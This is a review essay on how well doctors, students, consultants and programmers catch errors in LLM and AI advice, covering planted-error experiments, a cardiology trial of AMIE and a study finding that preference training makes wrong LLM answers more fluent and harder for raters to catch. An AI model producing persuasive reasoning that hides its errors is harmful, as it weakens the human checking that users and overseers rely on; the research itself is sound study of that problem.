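It is hard to check an answer to a question you couldn't answer yourself. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 111 medical students were given 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. One group got no explanations, another got correct AI explanations, and the third got AI explanations that the researchers had deliberately made plausible but wrong, often by drawing a false conclusion from accurate premises.

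Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, reports that students without explanations answered 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 23% for those with correct explanations and 9% for those with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% among students with no explanations.

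Both correct and misleading explanations made students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations did more harm than correct ones did good. Students shown false explanations chose the option those explanations promoted in about 64% of all their answers (70% of the 91% that were wrong). If students had followed correct explanations as readily, they would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, not 23%, so simple deference to AI can't account for both results. The correct explanations may have been less persuasive or less direct about which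 option to choose, in which case the comparison doesn't fairly measure the benefit of accurate advice.

The students without explanations scored about as well as random guessing among five options. We can therefore learn a lot from the experiment about people who have almost no knowledge to check against, but little about practising doctors. Ong and colleagues also point out that taking a test is more artificial than working through cases with supervision.

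### Junior and senior residents

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) compare levels of experience more directly in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They asked 20 radiology residents, qualified doctors training as specialists, to assess 15 breast imaging cases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. The residents read descriptions instead of looking at images.

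Each case came with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk", a percentage and an interpretation. There were two versions of every case, one with an estimate that agreed with the radiologists and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct one, and each resident saw only one of the two. The residents graded the finding on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

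| | Right recommendation, correct AI estimate | Right recommendation, wrong AI estimate | Right BI-RADS group, correct AI estimate | Right BI-RADS group, wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% | 85.3% |

Wrong estimates had a large effect on the junior residents and almost none on the senior ones. The difference was greatest in cases of cancer, where the juniors recommended the right next step 92% of the time with a correct estimate and 48% with a wrong one. The seniors did so 88% of the time with a correct estimate and 96% with a wrong one, an increase that may be due to chance.

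The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The seniors gave correct estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while the juniors' medians were 4 and 3. The juniors therefore had some sense that the wrong estimates were less trustworthy, but often followed them anyway. They may not have had a firm enough opinion of their own to replace the AI's. Even when the AI's estimates were correct, the juniors put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group, which Dusunceli Atman and colleagues take as a sign of a skill gap unrelated to AI.

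Each group had only ten residents, and no group worked without AI. All the seniors had both more years of training and a completed rotation in breast radiology, so the experiment can't show which of the two protected them. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 points, which made them easier to challenge than slight errors would be.

Older research gives less reason to rely on experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI that was not an LLM. Sánchez's review reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply in a mammography experiment on automation bias when the AI suggestions were wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude from the earlier literature that experience reduces the risk of being misled but doesn't remove it.

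Doctors may also lose some of the skill they gained through experience once they use AI routinely. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they started using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed between the two periods. But if AI use did weaken their skills, a doctor's ability to catch the AI's errors today is a poor predictor of the same doctor's ability after several years of using it.

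### Clinicians who weren't misled

In a study of skin disease, by contrast, clinicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that researchers showed medical images and AI predictions to primary care providers and to people without medical training. Some participants also saw an LLM's explanation of the prediction. The non-experts tended to trust these explanations whether they were right or wrong.

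Orson Xu, the lead author, attributes the difference to how the two groups used the explanations. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's answer with it, whereas a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the results for the radiology residents and another finding of the skin study, that people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

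The comparison between clinicians and non-experts is imperfect because they had different tasks. The non-experts only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had to list possible diagnoses for a range of conditions.

The study is harder to reconcile with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, whose participants were also physicians. One possible reason for the difference is that an image gives a doctor an immediate impression that doesn't depend on the AI, whereas a written case with several plausible diagnoses takes longer to work through. A recommendation available from the start can shape how the doctor reads the case. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same doctors both kinds of task.

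### Sixty patients and a useless drug

A doctor who can't recognize a wrong answer might still learn to distrust an AI if patients keep doing better or worse than it predicts. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way. The AI in the study was a fictitious system that sorted patients into categories, not an LLM, but the same question applies to any tool whose errors show up only in later outcomes.

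The researchers recruited the physicians through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. The AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

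In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 50, the difference between the two rates. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was zero.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct value |
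|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and still believed the labels after seeing all 60 outcomes. They had an average of 13 years' experience in the first experiment and almost 11 in the second. In the first experiment only, Vinas and colleagues also measured the physicians' general attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither had a detectable effect on whom they treated.

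Physicians who followed the AI's advice saw less of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Missing evidence can't fully explain the physicians' mistake in the second experiment. The average physician there left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would have recovered anyway. That was enough to suggest that the drug did nothing, yet the physicians rated it as moderately effective even for the patients whom the AI had labelled as less sensitive.

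Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to trust the system. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors should ordinarily follow established classifications unless they have strong evidence against them. But this doesn't explain why the physicians rated a useless drug as effective, since they could judge the drug just by comparing recoveries with and without it.

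The result casts doubt on the idea that professionals will adjust their checking as they learn how often a tool is wrong. These physicians got immediate, unambiguous feedback on every decision and still didn't learn how often the tool was wrong. By contrast, a psychologist who accepts a false explanation for a patient's low mood may wait months for an outcome, and the patient may get better or worse for other reasons.

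### Fewer errors despite the hallucinations

An LLM that sometimes misleads doctors can still improve their work overall. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE, an experimental medical system that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, working from the patients' records. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one without AMIE and one who could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions.

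Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the assessments without knowing which had involved AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments with AMIE and 24.3% of those without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments with AMIE and 37.4% of those without it. The specialists preferred the assessment with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one without it in 32.7%.

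In the study by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the errors were AMIE's own rather than planted. The cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, and no hallucination in 91.6%. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that did not appear in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it directly. In another, it concluded that two measurements of the heart's pumping function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests. AMIE did not have access to the dates.

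These examples show that specialists can catch both invented findings and faulty inferences when they have the original records. We don't know how many hallucinations the cardiologists missed, because the trial counted only those they reported. The lower rate of errors in the finished assessments is stronger evidence, because other specialists identified the errors and their count included mistakes that the cardiologists had accepted from AMIE. It shows that AMIE helped more than it harmed in these cases, but not that the cardiologists detected most of its errors.

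### Doctors who might have done better by trusting more

In an earlier trial, doctors gained almost nothing from access to an LLM that outscored them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomized 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 didn't save doctors significant time either.

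GPT-4's answers scored 92%, far above the average for physicians who had access to it. The physicians therefore didn't get the full benefit of GPT-4, but the gap doesn't show that they under-relied on it by dismissing what it told them. They wrote their own questions and could have asked about one detail of a case instead of giving GPT-4 the whole description, so they may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

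The cardiologists, by contrast, could see AMIE's complete assessment. They were also working on rare conditions outside their main expertise, and the researchers had used feedback from specialists to adapt AMIE to those conditions. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that earlier trials did worse because they used general-purpose LLMs.

Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of LLM advice would reduce the harm in a trial like Qazi and colleagues', but could worsen Goh and colleagues' result unless the doctors also got better at telling right advice from wrong.

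### What a planted error can show

These experiments randomly assign which doctors see wrong LLM output, so they are good evidence that it causes worse decisions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens at work.

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the recommendations shown to physicians in the flawed-advice group were wrong, and in the German experiment half of the abstracts were false. AMIE's users reported a clinically significant hallucination in only 6.5% of cases. If wrong advice lowers the accuracy of top diagnoses by 29 points but appears in 6.5% of cases, it lowers average accuracy by about two points, which correct advice in the other cases could easily offset. A trial with planted errors is therefore a poor guide to whether doctors are better off with an LLM or without one.

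Asgari and colleagues found few wrong sentences in the LLM-written notes they reviewed, but there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. A doctor who reads many such notes a day will often encounter a serious error.

People may also behave differently when errors are common or when they expect them. A physician who catches one absurd recommendation has a reason to examine the next one more closely. Some studies inadvertently draw attention to possible errors. The radiology residents had to rate their confidence in every AI estimate, and the German physicians had to rate the accuracy of every abstract, which few doctors do at work. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments got no warning that the AI might be wrong. Such a warning can make a difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175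 students who played clinicians, found that participants took on less of an AI's bias if they had heard about the risk of error. So the detection rate in an experiment may be higher or lower than in a clinic, depending partly on the instructions.

The results also depend on how persuasively the researchers write the errors. In Teng and colleagues' study, the most persuasive false explanations led 82% of students to the wrong option, compared with 18% of students without explanations. For the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%. The increase in wrong answers was thus more than three times as large for the most persuasive errors, with the same students and the same kind of question. An LLM's natural mistakes may be cruder or subtler than the planted ones. It also matters less that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are now outdated, because although a better model makes fewer mistakes of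 its own, the researchers chose how many errors the doctors saw.

Written cases are easier than real practice in some ways and harder in others. A doctor at work can examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study could do none of these things, but they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that none reports how often doctors noticed that something was missing. The errors planted in them were false claims, misleading explanations and wrong recommendations. The cardiology trial gives some indirect evidence about omissions. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed nothing in all but seven cases (93.5%), but the specialists who judged the finished work found important content missing from 19 of the 107 assessments written with AMIE's help. The cardiologists may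 have left out some content that AMIE had included, but the result is also what one would expect if doctors often fail to notice an LLM's omissions.

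## Experiments with other professionals and general users

People outside medicine also accept many of an LLM's wrong answers. They reject more of them when they are paid for being right and learn immediately whether they were. Most of this evidence comes from people solving puzzles. There is less evidence on professionals, and the best of it comes from an experiment with management consultants and a small study of people repairing database queries.

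### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out what the ball costs. Many people say ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

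In the first of their three studies, Shaw and Nave had 359 people come to a university laboratory and answer questions that had tempting wrong answers. They randomly assigned 238 people to have access to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, while the other 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Using the chatbot was optional, and participants opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

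The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. It is more informative to compare participants with the people who worked alone, who got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. These averages include questions on which participants never opened the chatbot. If having it available made no difference to accuracy on those questions, then on the questions where people did use it, its correct answers raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points and its wrong answers lowered it by about 27.

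The correct answers helped more than the wrong ones hurt, whereas Teng and colleagues concluded the opposite about medical students. One reason may be that participants got more than half of the answers wrong without help, which left more room for improvement than for harm.

The chatbot also made people more confident, although it was wrong about half the time. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. People who got more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy.

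Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. Participants filled out the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the trust they reported.

### A bonus, immediate feedback and a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave then tested what changes this behaviour. In one study of 450 people recruited online, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. In another study of 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. Everyone in both studies had the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen question.

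If overruling the chatbot counts as rejecting its output, the results give a detection rate, a false alarm rate and an approximate d′:

| | Wrong answers overruled | Correct answers overruled | d′ | Questions right without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 | 45.8% |
| Timer study, no limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 | 46.9% |
| Timer study, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 | 32.6% |
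| Bonus study, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 42.4% |
| Bonus study, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 64.2% |

With the bonus and feedback, people overruled more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly fewer of its correct ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

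Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. The money may have made people try harder, which would also explain why they got more questions right without the chatbot. Someone who has already worked out that the ball costs five cents can easily reject the chatbot's answer of ten cents. Or the feedback may have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong.

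The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments kept believing an AI's false labels despite feedback on 60 patients' outcomes. The puzzle solvers' feedback was easier to learn from because it identified particular answers as wrong, whereas a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it.

The 30-second limit barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it), but they accepted fewer correct answers, 67.4% instead of 80.3%. That drop may be partly due to people running out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered question as wrong.

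In Shaw and Nave's pooled data from all their studies, people overruled the chatbot's wrong answer and gave the right one 19.7% of the time. The bonus and feedback raised this share by about 19 points, to 37.1%, and the time limit lowered it by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave another wrong answer rose by about eight points under the time limit, to 13.8%.

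The time limit therefore made it harder for people to find the right answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether it made them more willing to accept a wrong one. The combined figures imply that people under the time limit accepted 80% of wrong answers, but the figure in the timer study's own results is 72.3%. The two calculations may treat unanswered questions differently.

When the chatbot was correct, it also greatly helped people who were short of time. Under the time limit, participants who used it at least twice got 71.3% of the questions right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 32.6% on the question everyone answered without it. A clinician with thirty patients has a similar reason to use an LLM and little time to notice its errors.

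None of these participants had a professional duty to get the answer right, and a 20-cent bonus is a much weaker incentive than the threat of a malpractice suit. But the puzzles should have been easy to check, because a person can often test an answer with a little arithmetic, as in the bat-and-ball problem. The high acceptance rates show that a quick way to check an answer doesn't help much if people don't think to use it.

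### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

An LLM also misled many management consultants, whose job is to analyse problems. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. As the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026) points out, generative AI had then been publicly available for less than a year, so the consultants had had little time to learn its weaknesses.

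On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants with access to it worked about 25% faster, and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality. The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 handled it badly, though it too looked like ordinary consulting work. Consultants with GPT-4 were also faster on this task, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right, averaged across those who had only GPT-4 and those who also received an overview of prompting.

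Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved the problem. Consultants were assigned to groups at random, so about the same share of those with GPT-4 would have solved it without help. At least 19 in every 100 consultants with GPT-4 therefore got it wrong despite being able to solve it themselves, and a lack of expertise can't explain their mistakes.

The experiment doesn't prove that misplaced trust caused the errors, though that is the obvious explanation. Some consultants may have seen little reason to check the answer because little depended on it. Others may have checked it and missed the mistake, or spent their time improving the prose instead of redoing the analysis. All of them would have handed in a wrong answer, and most would have finished sooner than a colleague working alone.

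Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, which is also the wrong comparison for measuring trust. Lijo points out that in the theory of over-trust, the comparison is between a user who overrates a tool and one who knows how often it errs. Lijo suggests telling some participants the LLM's error rate on the task, or varying what they lose by being wrong. If consultants who knew the error rate checked more and made fewer mistakes, the others had probably been trusting GPT-4 too much.

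The effect of the overview of prompting is hard to interpret for the same reason. Consultants who received it finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone and were wrong more often. The overview may have made them trust GPT-4 more. It may also have helped them get more persuasive answers from GPT-4, which would mislead even a consultant whose trust hadn't changed.

### Suspecting an error, checking and relying

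Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) offer a way to separate these explanations in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They review research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers provide for customers, patients and staff. They distinguish scepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification, and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding.

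A person can suspect that an answer is wrong and still use it, or reject it without checking. A consultant who hands in GPT-4's mistake may never have suspected it, may have suspected it but not checked, or may have checked and missed it. More time would help a consultant who suspected a mistake and lacked time to check, but not one who had no doubts.

Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies by what each one examined. All 18 looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism. They count the consultant experiment as a study of reliance alone. Most research can therefore show that people accepted a wrong answer, but not at which point they could have avoided it.

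The review also shows that people's satisfaction with a tool is a poor guide to whether it misled them. In one experiment, participants chose cars using either an LLM or a conventional search engine. They found the LLM more satisfying even when it led to less accurate decisions. In another experiment, members of the public used LLMs to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the LLMs alone, and no better than people using whatever resources they normally would. Those using LLMs may have left out symptoms the LLMs needed or ignored good advice, so the results don't show that they failed to catch LLM errors.

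Blanchard and colleagues also cite evidence that people seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Checking a chatbot's answer interrupts a customer who is trying to get a refund, and checking a summary interrupts a psychologist who is preparing for a session.

### Testing a database query

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how people check queries in SQL, a language for requesting information from a database. They recorded the screens of 16 people repairing queries and asked them to think aloud. Each query ran without an error message but didn't do what its description required.

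Half of the participants had less than a year's experience with SQL, and only four had more than six years'. Each participant could attempt up to four queries, with 20 minutes per query. They could use ChatGPT and a search engine on three of the queries, but only the search engine on the fourth. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.4 for most participants and GPT-5.5 for the last three.

| | With ChatGPT and search | With search only |
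|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 | 5 |
| Finished and correct | 23 | 1 |
| Median mental demand | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Median effort | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Median frustration | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The last three rows come from the NASA-TLX. Participants found the work less demanding with ChatGPT and finished more of it, although Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because each person did only one task without it. Nine of the 32 solutions participants finished with ChatGPT were wrong. Participants correctly answered only 14 of 24 questions about how the queries worked, so the lower effort doesn't mean they understood what they handed in.

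The researchers put the mistakes in the queries, not in ChatGPT's advice, so these wrong solutions don't measure how many LLM errors people missed. When the researchers gave the same problems to GPT-5.4 directly, its repairs were right 90–100% of the time. Many participants never gave ChatGPT the instructions or information it needed to do as well. Only about a quarter of their prompts asked it to find or fix the error, and more than half of the prompts that referred to a query left out both the task description and the structure of the database. Some participants withheld information on purpose because they wanted a hint rather than a solution.

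The study does show how people test an answer. One participant suspected that a query was counting a customer's bonus points in every month, when it should count them only in months when the customer reaches 700 units. The participant could read the query line by line to work out what it does, or add an invented customer with 650 units in March and run the query. If it returns bonus points for March, it is wrong, however convincing ChatGPT's explanation was.

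Running a query produces evidence that doesn't depend on how well anyone explained it, whereas someone rereading a paragraph of prose has only the words to go on. A person can also rerun the query after every change, or run one part at a time to find the mistake.

A test exposes an error only if the person chooses a case that the error affects and knows what the result should be. For example, a customer who reaches 800 units every month gets the same bonus from the correct query and the faulty one. Thirteen of the 16 participants ran their candidate queries to look for error messages and see whether the output seemed right, and 13 also traced the logic step by step. Only three checked individual rows against the requirements. Two said they would have built a small test database if they'd had more time.

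Participants often missed errors when they checked their solutions. They checked at least one candidate solution in 34 of the 37 tasks they finished, with or without ChatGPT. Thirteen of the 37 final solutions were wrong, so at least ten wrong solutions came from tasks in which participants had done some checking. They spent a median of 1.3 minutes on checking, compared with 5.5 minutes on understanding the problem.

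ChatGPT also changed the order of work in eight tasks, where participants evaluated its proposed repair before they had developed one themselves. They therefore had no solution of their own to compare it with. One participant said he couldn't verify a solution that ChatGPT merely presented as correct, so he used ChatGPT to help him think instead.

Recomputing a figure has the same strengths and limits as running a query. The psychologist can check the arithmetic in the LLM's summary by averaging the nightly sleep figures herself, but no calculation on those figures will show why the patient's mood fell.

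### The missing experiments with lawyers and accountants

Controlled experiments on how well lawyers or accountants catch an LLM's errors are scarce. Blanchard and colleagues list none in their review, and in the closest study they include, people received LLM advice on questions from the US law school admission test. Williams found the same gap in research on legal AI. False citations in court filings show that some lawyers don't check, but they don't show how many errors other lawyers catch.

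In the experiment that most resembles accounting, Lijo planted wrong figures in briefs about company filings, and an LLM reviewed them. Recomputing a total is much like running a query, so the query study's results may apply to that part of an accountant's job. They are less likely to apply to a lawyer deciding whether a precedent supports an argument, which no calculation can settle.

### What domain knowledge contributes

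Blanchard and colleagues describe two reasons a reader may doubt an LLM's answer. Something in it may seem implausible, inconsistent or in conflict with what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that a certain kind of content, such as citations or numbers, is often wrong, and check it even if it looks fine.

Domain knowledge helps most with the first route. If the summary gave the patient a depression score higher than the questionnaire allows, the psychologist would notice at once, but someone without training might not. The senior radiology residents who resisted wrong AI estimates could use their knowledge this way because those estimates were far from the correct ones.

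Expertise doesn't help a professional notice a false detail that is plausible. The psychologist knows that a man who is sleeping badly and getting more depressed could well have a panic attack at work, so her training makes the invented attack easier to believe. To catch the error, she has to know what this patient said.

Lijo's test on an AI reviewer produced a similar pattern. Some planted errors replaced one company's figure with another's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. When the reviewer could look up between one and nine figures, it corrected 89% of these errors. It corrected only 44–67% of each of the other kinds, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped, which don't duplicate a number. An LLM isn't a human expert, but people also have to decide which figures to check, and a duplicated number gives them a reason to check it.

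Experts can also fail to use the knowledge they have. Most of the consultants could have solved the problem that GPT-4 got wrong, but many didn't solve it once they had its answer. Their knowledge would have helped only if they had worked through the problem themselves or noticed something odd in the answer.

The second route depends on knowing the tool as well as the subject. Some participants in Sullivan and colleagues' study adjusted their trust in this way. One no longer doubted ChatGPT on SQL syntax because it had so often been right about it. We don't know how well this works in general, since none of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared how carefully people check different kinds of content. But they report that, in three domains, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. A psychologist who knows that LLM summaries sometimes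 invent events can look up every event in the notes, including those that seem typical of her patient.

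## Whether more accurate models make their errors easier to see

LLMs have become much more accurate, but some evidence suggests that their remaining errors are harder to notice. A doctor may spot a wrong diagnosis if one of the reasons given for it contradicts the patient's record, but may well miss it if every reason looks sound.

### Judging an answer with and without its reasons

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu and colleagues propose a way to measure how much an LLM's reasons help a rater judge whether its answer is right. The rater, who may be a person or another LLM, sees only the question and the answer in one condition, and also sees the LLM's reasons in the other.

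Each answer then belongs to one of four cells, depending on whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the first judgment was right or wrong. Error verifiability is the average of the four cells' scores:

v = (a + b + c + d) / 4

Each letter is the share of answers in one cell that the rater judges correctly after seeing the reasons. A score of 1 means the rater is always right, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

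Suppose that an LLM answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Without the reasons, a rater accepts 80 of the right answers and rejects ten. The rater also rejects five of the wrong answers and accepts the other five. The table gives the number of correct judgments after the rater has seen three different kinds of reasons:

| | Right, accepted at first (80) | Right, rejected at first (10) | Wrong, rejected at first (5) | Wrong, accepted at first (5) | Overall accuracy | Error verifiability |
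|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that always convince | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Reasons that change no judgment | 80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 85% | 0.50 |
| Reasons that expose errors | 76 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 90% | 0.76 |

The first and third kinds of reasons lead to the same overall accuracy, but with the first kind the rater catches no errors. Giving wrong answers as much weight as right ones makes this difference visible. The rater's first judgment also matters. In the second row, the rater could already spot half of the wrong answers unaided, so a score that ignored the first judgment would be 0.69 even though the reasons contributed nothing.

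Under this weighting, five answers count as much as 80, so a few judgments can change the score a lot. The problem is worst for very accurate models, because half of their score depends on a handful of wrong answers.

### Students who did as well without reasons

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 19 university students who had passed a maths and English test. The study used 40 LLM answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without reasons and eight different ones with reasons. They had at most four minutes per answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

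The students were right 83.6% of the time without reasons and 80.9% of the time with them. Each condition had about 150 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be due to chance. The study is too small to show that the reasons did harm, or to rule out that they helped a little.

These students could mostly work out for themselves whether an answer was right, so they had little to gain from seeing the reasons. LLM raters that had to judge immediately were right 55.0% of the time without reasons and 84.8% with them. When the raters could first reason about the problem, they were right 85.0% of the time without seeing any, so the reasons would have added little. Similarly, a doctor who has already made a diagnosis may learn little from an LLM's reasons, but one who is short of time may depend on them.

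In the rest of the study, three small LLMs did all the rating: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but the students and LLMs still disagreed in many cases.

### Fewer wrong answers, but harder to catch

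Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of quiz questions, using 200 questions from each. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest error verifiability. These are the results for four of them on grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Answers right | Error verifiability | Wrong answers caught, if accepted at first | Wrong answers caught, if rejected at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
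| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.76 | 47% | 72% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.79 | 51% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.64 | 22% | 43% |

The last column is the most worrying. Raters correctly rejected these answers when they saw no reasons, but accepted about three-quarters of them after seeing DeepSeek-V3's reasons.

An accurate model's errors can also be easy to see. On harder maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% right and had the highest error verifiability of the seven models, 0.83. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and nobody has published the same measurements for the replacements.

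There are also reasons to doubt that the accurate models' explanations led raters to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the 200 questions wrong, and those few questions determine half of its score. They were probably also the hardest questions, which small LLM raters would struggle to judge whatever the explanation. Sorting the answers by the first judgment only partly corrects for this. The raters could also reason before their first judgment but not before their second, so they may have accepted some wrong answers because they had stopped working on the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future studies attach identical reasons to different models' answers, which would help to separate these possible causes.

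### What preference training changes

It is cleaner to compare the same model at different stages of its training. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers. They may then use pairs of answers to train it to favour the one that people or another AI preferred. Zhu and colleagues measured error verifiability at each stage for two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

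When Tulu3.1-8B went through preference training, its accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. But after reading the reasons, raters caught 60.2% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, down from 71.7%. That share rose back to 65.6% in the final version of the model. Zhu and colleagues think that preference training makes every answer more fluent and so removes clues that an answer is wrong.

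The same thing happened fairly consistently across both models and four sets of questions. Raters' scores fell in 14 of the 16 cells of wrong answers and rose in 14 of the 16 cells of right answers. So preference training mainly made raters more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Overall error verifiability rose in six of the eight comparisons because the gain on right answers outweighed the loss on wrong ones. This is little help to a professional whose job is to catch errors, since the detection rate still fell.

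Training as a whole made errors easier to judge. Error verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the pretrained model to the final one in all eight comparisons. Most of the gain came from training on examples, before preference training began.

### Confidence that doesn't reach the reader

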